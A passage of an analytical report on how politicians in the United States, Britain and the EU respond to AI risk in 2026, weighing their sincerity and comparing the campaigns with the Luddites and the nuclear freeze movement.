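Kelly's and Gallego's plans would help people who lose their jobs, but they wouldn't stop a company from building AI it couldn't control. Khanna and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who co-sponsored Sanders's ban on superintelligence, go furthest toward preventing that. In Fakti's *Democrats prepare an artificial intelligence plan*, Connor Leahy, director of the campaign group ControlAI, says congressional interest in banning AI self-improvement has risen sharply. Leahy campaigns for such limits, so the number of sponsors in the new Congress will be better evidence.

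### Five tests of sincerity

Nobody can observe a motive directly. What people can observe is behaviour, and it is informative only where a sincere politician and an opportunist would probably act differently. Five questions meet that condition reasonably well:

1. Did the politician speak before the issue was popular?
2. Did speaking cost them votes, money or allies?
3. Do they say the same thing to every audience?
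4. Have they proposed measures detailed enough for someone to oppose?
5. Did they act when they had the power to?

A hypothetical example shows why timing matters. Suppose that half of all politicians are sincerely worried about AI. If 90 per cent of the sincere ones and 80 per cent of the others spoke up in September 2026, a politician who spoke up then would have a 53 per cent chance of being sincere, barely above the initial 50 per cent. If 30 per cent of the sincere ones and only 5 per cent of the others had spoken up in 2025, a politician who spoke up that year would have an 86 per cent chance of being sincere.

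Different AI dangers became popular political issues at different times. Axios' *AI's populist moment* (2026) reported that candidates of both parties were already trying out messages about jobs and corporate power in February 2026. Hardly any of them talked about losing control of AI until September.

| Politician | Spoke early | Bore a cost | Same to every audience | Detailed measures | Acted in power |
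|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Yes; proposed his ban five days before Coxon's post | Some; building unions oppose his moratorium, but his seat is safe | Mostly; raised extinction in both Fox News and The Wall Street Journal, though late in each piece | Yes | Untested; in the minority until January |
| Khanna | On workers, yes; on self-improving AI, September 2026 | Probably; he represents Silicon Valley | Unknown | Yes | Untested; in the minority until January |
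| Newsom | Yes, with an order on AI in 2023 | Little in 2026 | Unknown | Yes | Mixed; signed several laws, vetoed SB 1047 |
| Pritzker | Partly; warned about daily life in March 2026 | Little | Unknown | Yes | Yes; signed an audit law in July 2026 |
| Hawley | Yes; fought the 2025 ban on state AI laws | Yes; opposes Trump's policy | Unknown | Yes, with Democratic co-sponsors | Partly; investigated OpenAI |
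| DeSantis | On jobs, yes; on loss of control, unknown | Some; differs from Trump | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear |

The column on audiences is nearly empty because donors are the most revealing audience, and reporters rarely hear what politicians tell them. Public statements offer a few clues. Ocasio-Cortez sponsored a ban on superintelligence, but told her email list that the biggest threat to humanity was the tech oligarchs themselves. Abdul El-Sayed, running for the Senate in Michigan, told a town hall that AI was an existential risk that kept him up at night. Cait Conley, a Democrat in a close New York House race, won cheers at a rally by promising to ban data centres and didn't mention any wider danger from AI. But leaving out a fear is weaker evidence of insincerity than denying it, because candidates leave most of their opinions out of a speech.

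DeSantis is the hardest of the six to rate. In late 2025 he said AI could undercut white-collar jobs and asked why the government would subsidise it, as quoted in NBC News Clone's *AI becomes a political wedge issue, creating odd bedfellows across parties*. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that he also favours protecting consumers from AI's harms. Neither position shows whether he fears losing control of AI. A fair judgment would have to rest on the AI bills he pushed for and signed as governor, because in that office he had the power to act on his concerns.

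### Newsom's veto and other changes of mind

Newsom's record contains the most direct conflict. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI developers to have a way to turn their models off and to submit safety protocols to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they controlled threatened the public. Many prominent AI researchers supported the bill, while Meta, OpenAI and industry groups opposed it. Newsom said the bill would give the public a "false sense of security" and didn't distinguish enough between uses of AI.

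Two years later, Newsom ordered his own officials to look into kill switches. The cynical reading is that he follows the industry. OpenAI opposed the bill he vetoed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the two he signed in September. OpenAI announced its support for the auditor law at about the time Newsom's office announced his signature, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. The leading companies are also "already working toward" kill switches, according to Curi (2026), *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus*.

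The charitable reading is that AI became much more dangerous between 2024 and 2026, so Newsom reached a different decision by the same standards. He had also signed a milder transparency law, SB 53, in between. California's legislators passed the auditor bills in August, so Coxon can have affected only the timing of Newsom's signature. Still, Newsom has yet to sign a major AI safety law that the leading companies united in opposing, and until he does, we can't tell from his laws whether he would make sacrifices for his views.

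Pritzker's law is also weak evidence of conviction. It requires the largest developers to have outsiders check every year whether they follow their own safety policies. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* calls it "not a particularly burdensome bill" and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. But Pritzker signed it about two months before Coxon resigned, which makes it stronger evidence than a press release issued the day after the resignation. He had told CBS News in March that AI would turn everything "upside down" within about three years.

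Shapiro changed his position more than either of them. In June 2025 he announced a $20 billion Amazon investment in Pennsylvania, saying "We are already all in on AI." By August 2026 his administration was attacking "irresponsible" data centres. Voters had turned against data centres in the meantime, so his change is weaker evidence of conviction than an unpopular one would have been. But voters had also seen more data centres by then, and a governor is supposed to listen to residents.

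Khanna has also changed his position. He rejected a moratorium on data centres in February 2026, but in August Otterbein and Thompson counted him as one of only two possible candidates who supported a pause to some degree, and in September he co-sponsored the superintelligence ban. He could lose support among technology workers and donors in his district, but he has an obvious reason to accept that loss. Cappelletti and Sloan report in *Democrats' victory was clear. The party's future is not* that after the midterms he said he would spend the holidays considering a run for president.

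Hawley's actions suggest conviction because his party held the White House and both chambers of Congress, and he could have stayed quiet, as most Republicans did. Instead he used his subcommittee to investigate OpenAI, and he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed the leaders of Congress for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But he may also want to be president, and being hard on technology companies would make him stand out in a Republican primary.

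The tests work equally well on politicians who want AI built fast. JD Vance warned European leaders against burdensome regulation in February 2025. In September 2026, with public opinion moving the other way, he said that AI companies' requests for government oversight felt like a "Trojan horse". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, finds his attitude remarkably consistent. But Vance hasn't yet had to give up much for his opinion, because the president and his party's technology donors share it.

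### Is AI a wedge issue?

A politician can be sincere about an issue that also splits the other party, so whether AI is a wedge issue and whether a politician is sincere about it need separate evidence. In late 2025, NBC called AI a wedge because it divided each party internally, but strictly, a wedge divides the other side more. AI split Republican politicians, with populists opposing allies of the technology investors, but it split Democratic politicians too.

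Voters are easier to compare than politicians. One measure of a party's division is the chance that two of its supporters, picked at random, disagree. If a share p of them hold a view, that chance is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 50 per cent when supporters split evenly.

In October's ABC poll, 80 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans wanted more federal regulation, so two random Democrats would disagree 32 per cent of the time and two random Republicans 50 per cent of the time. A Democrat who campaigns for more regulation is therefore raising an issue that divides Republicans more than Democrats. But in September's Politico poll, 58 per cent of Harris voters and 44 per cent of Trump voters chose a pause, so two random voters within either group would disagree 49 per cent of the time.

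AI regulation fits the definition of a wedge issue for Democrats, unlike a pause on AI development. But there is little sign that many Republicans who want regulation voted for a Democrat in November because of it. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports an October New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote.

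Republicans could also use AI against Democrats. A promise of data-centre jobs might attract construction workers whose unions oppose Sanders's moratorium. The progressive pollster Adam Carlson fears that Vance might instead become the first major presidential candidate other than Ocasio-Cortez to support a moratorium, which would make every Democrat who followed look slow. *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) reports a similar worry about Hawley among Democratic strategists.

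### Why the party in power finds it harder

Leicht argues that Republicans are less likely than Democrats to turn against AI, mainly because they are in office while it spreads. Voters won't believe an anti-AI message from a party whose president hosts technology executives and publicly backs their building projects, just as a party can't win on the economy after presiding over high inflation or run on peace after starting wars.

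Leicht adds that the jobs most exposed to AI are junior, white-collar and urban, so the people who hold them tend to vote Democratic. Republicans can tell their voters that AI replaces office workers in Democratic cities and creates construction work elsewhere. This message also fits the party's existing promise to bring back blue-collar jobs through tariffs.

Bannon, speaking from inside the movement, called Trump's alliance with the industry a "trap" because ordinary people on the left and the right both detest technology billionaires, according to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap*. Meyerson (2026), in *A Tectonic (or Techtonic) Shift in American Politics?*, suggests that the change may extend beyond AI. Republicans directed populist anger at cultural elites for decades, and Meyerson thinks it is now returning to economic ones. If so, the harm to Republicans could extend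 beyond the argument about data centres.

The autumn campaign only partly fits Leicht's theory. Byron Donalds won in Florida after promising to protect families from data centres. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium on data centres and in September called for an AI slowdown. He lost. Florida leans Republican and 2026 was a terrible year for the party, so neither result shows whether voters believed the message. But incumbency didn't stop Republicans from trying that message. It probably constrains Vance, who serves in the administration, much more than Hawley or a governor.

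Leicht's argument also applies to Democrats who govern. Shapiro and Pritzker both courted data centres before turning against them, and from January their party will share responsibility for whatever Congress does about AI.

### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

A politician can be both sincere and strategic, because politicians hold more beliefs than they have time to talk about and strategy helps them choose which to emphasise. Sanders's dislike of billionaires long predates their ownership of AI companies. All five strategists Winsor interviewed thought confronting the industry was both right and popular. An opportunist can also vote reliably for regulation while voters are watching, but motives matter when the popular choice is not the right one.

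At first, it won't be possible to tell conviction from calculation in the Democratic majority. Trump's veto would keep a very strict AI law from taking effect, so a Democrat can vote for one in 2027 without facing its consequences. Greg Casar has promised to call AI chief executives before Congress, which would please both people who fear the technology and people who just enjoy seeing billionaires made uncomfortable.

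A better test would be whether Democrats will give something up for AI rules. They could attach the rules to a defence or budget bill that Trump needs, at the risk of losing something else they want. They could also accept a modest law with Republican support. If they care mainly about 2028, they may prefer to leave the issue unresolved and campaign on it, while someone who believes Coxon's timetable would think it too risky to wait for the next president. Refusing a compromise wouldn't prove they were cynical, though, since a modest federal law might override stronger state ones.

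Governors can act without waiting for Trump. Pritzker, Moore and Shapiro could each support a state law that the AI companies oppose. Newsom and DeSantis have little time left to do so because both leave office in January. Newsom's committee has recommended giving the state power to limit the most dangerous systems. If he runs for president, his campaign will show whether he adopts the idea.

In the 2028 campaign, Democrats who are acting out of calculation should compete to sound toughest on AI in the primaries and then talk mostly about electricity bills in the general election, while those acting out of conviction should keep talking about control of AI, even in front of construction unions and technology donors. If a Democrat wins the presidency, many of the party's voters may start to trust the government with AI again, as Republicans did under Trump. Democrats who still want limits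 on what their own president can do with AI will then have the stronger claim to sincerity.

Hawley's test comes sooner, in January, when he loses his subcommittee chairmanship and Senate Democrats will start looking for Republican votes. Voting for a strict bill with Democratic sponsors would not help him with Trump and could hurt him in a Republican presidential primary.

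## Left-wing and populist parties in Britain and the European Union

Britain has no obvious counterpart to Hawley. Its main right-wing populist party, Reform UK, wants more data centres, and by May 2026 none of its MPs had joined the country's main parliamentary campaign on superintelligence. The politicians who had joined came mostly from Labour, the Greens, the Scottish and Welsh nationalists and the House of Lords. The European Union already has a broad AI law, so parties there have argued mainly over whether to delay it.

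### Greens, Labour and the unions

The Green Party of England and Wales promised cautious regulation of AI in its 2024 manifesto, according to Computer Weekly's *General election 2024* (2024), but its most prominent campaign has been about water. In August 2026, with most of the country in drought, its leader, Zack Polanski, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to pause data centre construction. Sheera (2026) reports in *Zack Polanski Calls for Temporary Ban on ‘Energy Guzzling’ Data Centres* that Britain has more than 500 data centres and expects at least 183 more. The government replied that a pause would send jobs abroad and leave the country dependent on foreign computing.

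Two weeks later, after Coxon's warning, the Greens brought forward a five-point plan that they had already been drafting. According to a Sky News report carried by Radio Royal, the plan includes a world body to regulate AI, a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, and protections to ensure that humans make key workplace decisions. The party also wants public money for AI "for the public good", and British infrastructure to replace American technology. It didn't explain how it would pay for this. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, agreed that AI needs regulation but called the plan "a hodge-podge of buzzwords". The plan is hard to reconcile with Polanski's pause, because Britain can hardly replace American computing without building data centres.

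On the Labour left, Frank Hansen's complaints about AI resemble those of the American AI ethics camp. His article for the magazine Chartist, *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, lists environmental damage, stolen data, badly paid workers in poor countries, lost jobs and a possible financial crash. Hansen wants Labour to keep its 2024 manifesto promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) cites the same promise as a reason to stop companies from building an uncontrollable superintelligence. People with different fears can therefore ask for the same bill and accuse the same ministers of breaking their word.

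The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, is mainly concerned with who controls AI at work. At its September congress, its general secretary, Paul Nowak, asked for workers to have more control over the technology and attacked "out of control companies driving dangerous AI". According to LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI*, Louise Haigh, the de facto deputy prime minister, told delegates that the benefits should not go only to "shareholders or tech bros"; Bannon also uses "tech bros" as an insult.

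International Business Times UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026) reports a warning from Jones, a former Labour Cabinet minister, that job losses from automation could reduce tax revenue while raising welfare costs, and provoke a "populist backlash".

### Reform UK

The fullest statement of Reform's views on AI is an essay by one of its MPs, Danny Kruger. Towler, the party's former head of press, summarises it sympathetically in *The Question the Machine Asks* and describes Kruger's main concern as national sovereignty. Kruger concedes that Britain will need American models for the foreseeable future, but he wants Britain to become so useful that the Americans depend on it too. That would require data centres and more electricity from gas, nuclear and renewables.

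The essay ends with Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, in which he insists that a machine has no body, experience or conscience. Towler takes from it the principle of "human supremacy", under which people should refuse any machine that won't serve them. Some American conservatives start from a similar belief and conclude that building a superintelligence is blasphemous. Kruger's essay presents this belief alongside a plan for building quickly.

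Reform would also find it harder to argue for AI rules on child safety grounds, the concern that brought many American conservatives into the fight over AI. The party has pledged to scrap the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful internet content. The Independent's *Reform pledges to scrap Online Safety Act over free speech concerns* quotes Reform's former chairman Zia Yusuf, who said the act suppressed free speech and did nothing to protect children. A party could oppose the act and still want rules for chatbots, but it would have to explain why it treats the two differently.

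Britain does not fit well with Leicht's theory that governing parties find it harder to turn against AI. Labour sounds increasingly alarmed despite being in office, while Reform, in opposition, wants to build data centres. This may be because Reform already blames high electricity prices on climate policy and so has less need to blame data centres. But one MP's essay does not commit the party, and its leader, Nigel Farage, could easily change course if residents near proposed data centres started voting on the issue.

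### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, began approaching British politicians in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. About three staff members have held more than 160 meetings, according to lgonza, co-author of an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum. Roughly half of the politicians who did not already support the cause signed ControlAI's statement after a meeting. By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The assessment comes from a group that works with ControlAI, but anyone can check the signatories' names.

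ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists 44 MPs. Here they are grouped by the party for which they were elected in 2024:

| Party | MPs who signed | Seats won in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 |
| Greens | 4 | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru (Welsh nationalists) | 4 | 4 |
| Conservatives | 3 | 121 |
| Liberal Democrats | 1 | 72 |
| Alliance (Northern Ireland) | 1 | 1 |
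| SDLP (Northern Ireland) | 1 | 2 |
| Reform UK | 0 | 5 |

Every Green elected in 2024 signed, but only 6 per cent of Labour's MPs did. The Labour figure probably understates support, because ministers can't easily join a campaign for a law that their government hasn't introduced. Many of the Labour signatories are on the party's left, including John McDonnell, Nadia Whittome and Bell Ribeiro-Addy. The peers who signed include Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative minister for AI, and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, so the campaign hardly fits Mudde's account of populism, which sets the "pure people" against the elite.

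The Greens' signatures are also better evidence of conviction than the September plan, since all four MPs had signed months before Coxon's post. But the statement doesn't commit them to much. By signing, they called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but not a ban, and described superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. The statement mentions extinction only as something scientists and chief executives have warned of.

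Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who has done most to turn the campaign into legislation, first proposed emergency powers to shut down data centres or AI systems. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported his amendment, from McDonnell to the Conservative Desmond Swayne. Data-centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and rehearse shutdowns, but could have challenged a shutdown in the High Court. The government rejected the idea, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

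On 8 September, the day of Coxon's post, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, so it can't have been a reaction to the news. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would cover systems that can seriously damage British security because they can displace or circumvent human authorities. It would also restrict the technical precursors of such systems, create criminal penalties and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

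Sobel's definition avoids a problem in Sanders's bill, which compares AI with human performance without specifying which humans. But a regulator would have to judge whether a system could overpower the state before the system had tried to. The part of Sanders's bill that covers AI able to disempower humanity would require a similar judgment.

Sobel told the Commons that "we need to take back control", using the slogan of the campaign to leave the EU. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the ban. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill was due for a second debate on 13 November, but backbenchers' bills seldom become law without the government's help.

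Some of the strongest language has come from the House of Lords, whose members don't face voters. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a debate on superintelligence in January 2026 by warning that there might be only about five years left to act, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes parliamentary records. Later that month the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked for an international moratorium. In his speech, also on Parallel Parliament, he cited a British committee's proposal to limit experiments on human embryos to their first 14 days, made long before scientists could keep embryos alive that long. He argued that a country can set a limit before anyone can cross it, and that others may then copy it. The embryo rule was easier to enforce, though, because no company was spending billions to get past the limit.

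Street protests have had less visible influence. PauseAI has demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London offices, but there is little evidence that this changed any politician's position. Its members had a more direct effect by helping an MP prepare for a December 2025 Commons debate on AI safety. The MP thanked them in the opening speech (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

### What Burnham accepted

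Burnham has accepted much of the campaigners' warning but not their bill. Later in the autumn he told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". Under it, people would keep control of AI systems, companies would report incidents quickly and independent experts would check how developers manage the risks.

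Britain has more expertise for this than most countries. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the American government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, an eighth of what Britain's AI Security Institute receives. But developers cooperate with the British institute voluntarily, and no British regulator can stop the release of a dangerous model, according to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. A law giving the institute power to demand access would be a more modest test of Burnham's sincerity than a ban, and he has the parliamentary majority to pass it.

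### The vote to delay the EU's AI Act

The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. So few members voted against it that none of the three largest groups (the centre right, the Socialists and the liberals) could have opposed it as a bloc, but the totals don't show how the smaller groups voted.

The vote of 16 June 2026 on the "AI omnibus", a package of amendments to the act, is much better documented. The package postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, to allow time for technical standards, and banned AI that makes fake nude images of people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* traces the ban to a scandal over Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. The package passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The figures for the main groups come from HowTheyVote.eu's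 *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew (liberals) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 |
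| Patriots for Europe (populist right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |

The Left was the only one of these groups to vote mostly against the package. The groups' motives are hard to infer because the package combined two very different measures, a delay and a ban on fake nudes. The Left's members presumably liked the ban, so they probably opposed the package because of the delay. Greens who voted yes may have disliked the delay but thought the ban worth having. The two right-wing groups may have abstained because they wanted to loosen the act further, or because they disliked EU rules on AI altogether.

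National politics also mattered. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the Patriots refused to support the final compromise and that most French Socialists and liberals abstained. The French Socialists had opposed the deal in an earlier, decisive vote.

An alliance like the one that defeated the American moratorium could not have stopped the omnibus. If every member who abstained had voted no, it would still have passed by 423 votes to 231.

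This vote was not about superintelligence either, since "high-risk" in the AI Act mostly refers to AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit and policing, which are the concerns of the AI ethics camp. ControlAI has begun a campaign about superintelligence in Germany, but its *Campaign Statement* for that country shows only one supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias Mieves. One sentence in the statement, apparently left over from another version, calls on Canada to negotiate a treaty.

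### Law, money and American companies

Existing law explains part of the difference from the United States. The left in the EU can defend an existing act, while British campaigners are still asking for the bill Labour promised. Neither group has had to fight preemption, the issue that first united Sanders's allies with Bannon's.

Campaign finance probably matters too. Britain limits what parties and outside groups can spend in a general election and bans paid political advertising on television, so nobody there could legally spend $8 million against a candidate, as Leading the Future did against Bores. Much smaller sums cause scandals in Britain. In September two senior Reform officials left their posts after undercover footage showed party officials arranging for a supposed foreign donor to pay £32,500 for polling that Farage had commissioned, according to LBC's *Farage threatens to declare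 'national emergency' and scrap House of Lords*. Farage says nothing illegal happened.

Companies can still seek influence by talking to ministers. In an assessment, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, so the count shows access but not what the companies gained from it. Britain also hasn't held a general election since July 2024, so AI's effect on votes there can't be compared with its effect in the American midterms.

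Proportional voting lets the European left oppose AI policy through a party of its own, while Sanders has to win over Democrats. The Left has about 45 seats in the European Parliament. In Britain, where the candidate with the most votes in each constituency wins, the Greens got more than 6 per cent of the vote in 2024 but less than 1 per cent of the seats. They can still put pressure on Labour by threatening to take its voters. These differences in voting systems may help explain why Democrats quarrel openly among themselves over AI, while in Europe the disagreement is often between parties. They don't explain why Reform and Bannon disagree.

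The location of the industry may be the most important difference. By Bregman's figures, the United States owns 74 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Europe less than 7 per cent. A European politician who attacks AI billionaires is therefore mostly attacking foreigners, which appeals to nationalists as well as socialists. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), published in the left-leaning New Statesman, describes British officials using foreign models to brief ministers and even to draft part of a law. It calls this a matter of sovereignty, and Kruger would agree.

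Location also limits what a national ban can do. Britain could stop Google DeepMind from building a superintelligence in London, but Google could move the work to California. Europe has more leverage over the supply of chips, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that makers of advanced chips need, but using that leverage would mean a confrontation with Washington.

The wish for independence can also lead people on the left to support building data centres. Bregman wants more of them in Europe because he fears that American companies will take the profits from AI, Europeans will lose their jobs, and the taxes that pay for hospitals and pensions will disappear. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that Britain can't afford to compete with the United States or China by building data centres, and notes that they are unpopular.

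## Earlier coalitions: Luddites, the nuclear freeze, NAFTA and climate change

Lord Hunt cited embryo research as a precedent for banning superintelligence, but most people in the argument over AI prefer one of four others. Opponents of data-centre moratoriums call the moratoriums' supporters Luddites. People who want a treaty cite nuclear arms control, Sanders cites free trade, and Bregman cites climate denial. Because people tend to choose the precedent that suits their conclusion, this section compares all four on who joined forces, what they won, and whether the parties ended up on opposite sides.

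### The Luddites, 1811–1816

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines, usually at night, and signed their threatening letters as Ned Ludd, a legendary weaver. The attacks began in Nottinghamshire in March 1811 and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire within two years. Many Luddites were skilled machine operators, and they chose their targets carefully. In the Midlands they wrecked the wide knitting frames that employers used to make cheap, inferior lace. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed the surface of finished cloth, attacked the shearing frames that could put them all out of work. In Lancashire the weavers fought the steam-powered looms that threatened their wages.

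The historian Malcolm Thomis argued in 1970 that the Luddites' attacks did not necessarily imply hostility to machinery, which was "just a conveniently exposed target". Eric Hobsbawm called them "collective bargaining by riot". Workshops were too scattered for a large strike, and the law banned trade unions, but workers could force an employer to listen by smashing his machines.

The Luddites were an alliance of trades with different demands. The Midlands knitters appealed to the authority of an old chartered company that already negotiated with employers. Workers in the north-west had no such body and asked for political reforms, including higher minimum wages and an end to child labour. Neighbours often protected the Luddites, and magistrates struggled to find informers. But the middle and upper classes backed the government, and few members of Parliament depended on weavers' votes.

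Lord Byron was one of the few who took the Luddites' side. On 27 February 1812 he told the House of Lords that he had not seen such "squalid wretchedness" in the most oppressed provinces of Turkey as he had in England. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death the next month. The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than the Duke of Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808, and in January 1813 it put more than 60 men on trial at York. Thirty went free, and many of the accused had nothing to do with the movement. The hangings and transportations largely ended the movement, which had neither won a law nor stopped the use of the machines.

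The Luddites' complaint is close to that of many on the left who say employers use AI to get around fair pay and decent work. Data centres, like the Luddites' machines, are also exposed targets for people whose real quarrel is with the owners. The big difference is that opponents of data centres can vote. Piqua's residents removed three commissioners without destroying any property, and no government would dare send troops against them. The Luddites' fears were also narrower, since nobody in 1812 thought that machines might escape their owners' control.

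People today usually use "Luddite" to mean someone who is afraid of progress. In December 2025 a writer for the conservative site Hot Air (2025) applied the word to socialists, after Sanders released a video calling for a data-centre moratorium. The writer partly agreed with Sanders, because Elon Musk and others in the industry also expect AI to replace many workers. But the writer thought a pause would let China race ahead. Bregman, who shares much of Sanders's politics, also rejects the Luddite answer. Merchant uses the word as a compliment, and named his newsletter after his history of the movement.

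Economists call the belief that machines cause lasting unemployment the "Luddite fallacy". They reason that a labour-saving machine lowers the cost of making cloth, competition then lowers the price, people buy more cloth, and the industry needs more workers again. But a cropper in 1812 might have starved before the new jobs arrived. The argument also assumes that people will do the extra work. If AI can do the new jobs as well as the old ones, cheaper goods needn't create more jobs for people.

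### The nuclear freeze, 1980–1984

In 1979 the main American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. Randall Forsberg, a young disarmament researcher, told them that December that the great majority of Americans would agree with them if the Soviet Union had to stop too. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which the historian Lawrence Wittner dates to April 1980 in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, asked both governments to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) credits much of the campaign's success to this demand, which people could understand without knowing any weapons physics.

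The demand also let people with different goals work together. Pacifists could support a freeze as a first step towards abolishing nuclear weapons, while a city council could support it just to stop the arms race getting worse. The organisers put their headquarters in St. Louis to keep the movement from looking like an East Coast peace group. Most of the large churches joined, as did the AFL-CIO, 25 national unions, and associations of nurses, paediatricians and mayors.

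The nuclear freeze organisers started with local votes. In November 1980, 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on a freeze supported it. Randy Kehler, one of the organisers, concluded that the issue "transcends party lines", as quoted in The Nation's *We Must Continue Fighting for the Impossible*. By March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings had endorsed the freeze. That autumn about a third of the American electorate could vote on it, and it won in nine of the ten states that did. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72 per cent, with 20 per cent opposed.

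These results closely resemble the November 2026 votes on data centres, but the freeze votes asked people about the danger itself and had no legal force. Many of the data-centre votes have legal force, but they were mostly about water, noise and electricity bills.

The freeze campaign became more complicated in Congress. Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982. The Congressional Research Service (1982) lists Ed Markey as the sponsor of the House version. In 2025, Markey helped remove the ban on state AI laws from the budget bill. The votes in the table come from The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze* and three Voteview records: *97th Congress > House > Vote 590*, *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* and *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*.

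| Date | Who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 1982 | House Foreign Affairs Committee | Backed a freeze 26–9, with seven Republicans in favour |
| 5 August 1982 | House | Replaced the freeze with a rival text on arms reductions, 204–202 |
| 4 May 1983 | House | Passed an amended freeze resolution, 278–149 |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate | Set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment, 58–40 |

Democrats gained House seats in the 1982 midterms, and the House passed the freeze resolution in 1983, but only after opponents had used 42 hours of debate to add exceptions. According to Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution*, one amendment would have revoked the freeze if arms reductions didn't follow within a "reasonable" period, to be defined by the negotiators. Another clause let the United States keep modernising and deploying weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. Bob Michel, the Republican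 leader, compared the result to "50 pounds of jello". Reagan still rejected it the day after the vote, according to the Reagan Library (1983), because he thought an immediate freeze would prevent a balance of forces.

Reagan had also supported a competing resolution that adopted the campaign's best word, "freeze". Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* describes the text, which the Democrat Henry Jackson and the Republican John Warner put forward with drafting help from the White House and which had 61 sponsors in the Senate. It called for a freeze only after both sides had reduced their weapons to equal levels, so it would have restrained neither side until then. The term "AI safety" is at least as easy to adopt, since even the Tech Right says it wants "guardrails".

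Reagan claimed in 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped to start the nuclear freeze campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated it. Joe Lonsdale's suggestion that Chinese propaganda is behind complaints about AI has a similar weakness, because a foreign government may well try to exploit a protest it did not create.

Kehler was right about voters but wrong about politicians. On one procedural vote during the House debate, 214 Democrats and no Republicans sided with the freeze's managers, while 160 Republicans and 34 Democrats voted the other way. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and their candidate, Walter Mondale, lost 49 states. Newspapers had already lost interest, and in 1987 the campaign merged with another peace group. Truthout's *Reviving the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* suggests that some eager politicians took the freeze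 to Congress too soon, before the campaign had fully mobilised the public.

#### Whether the freeze moved Reagan

The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze, but Wittner thinks the campaign won most of what it wanted. His best evidence is the timing of Reagan's statements. In April 1982, a month after the freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983, during large protests, he told his secretary of state that if things got "hotter and hotter" he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the peace movements had influenced his thinking.

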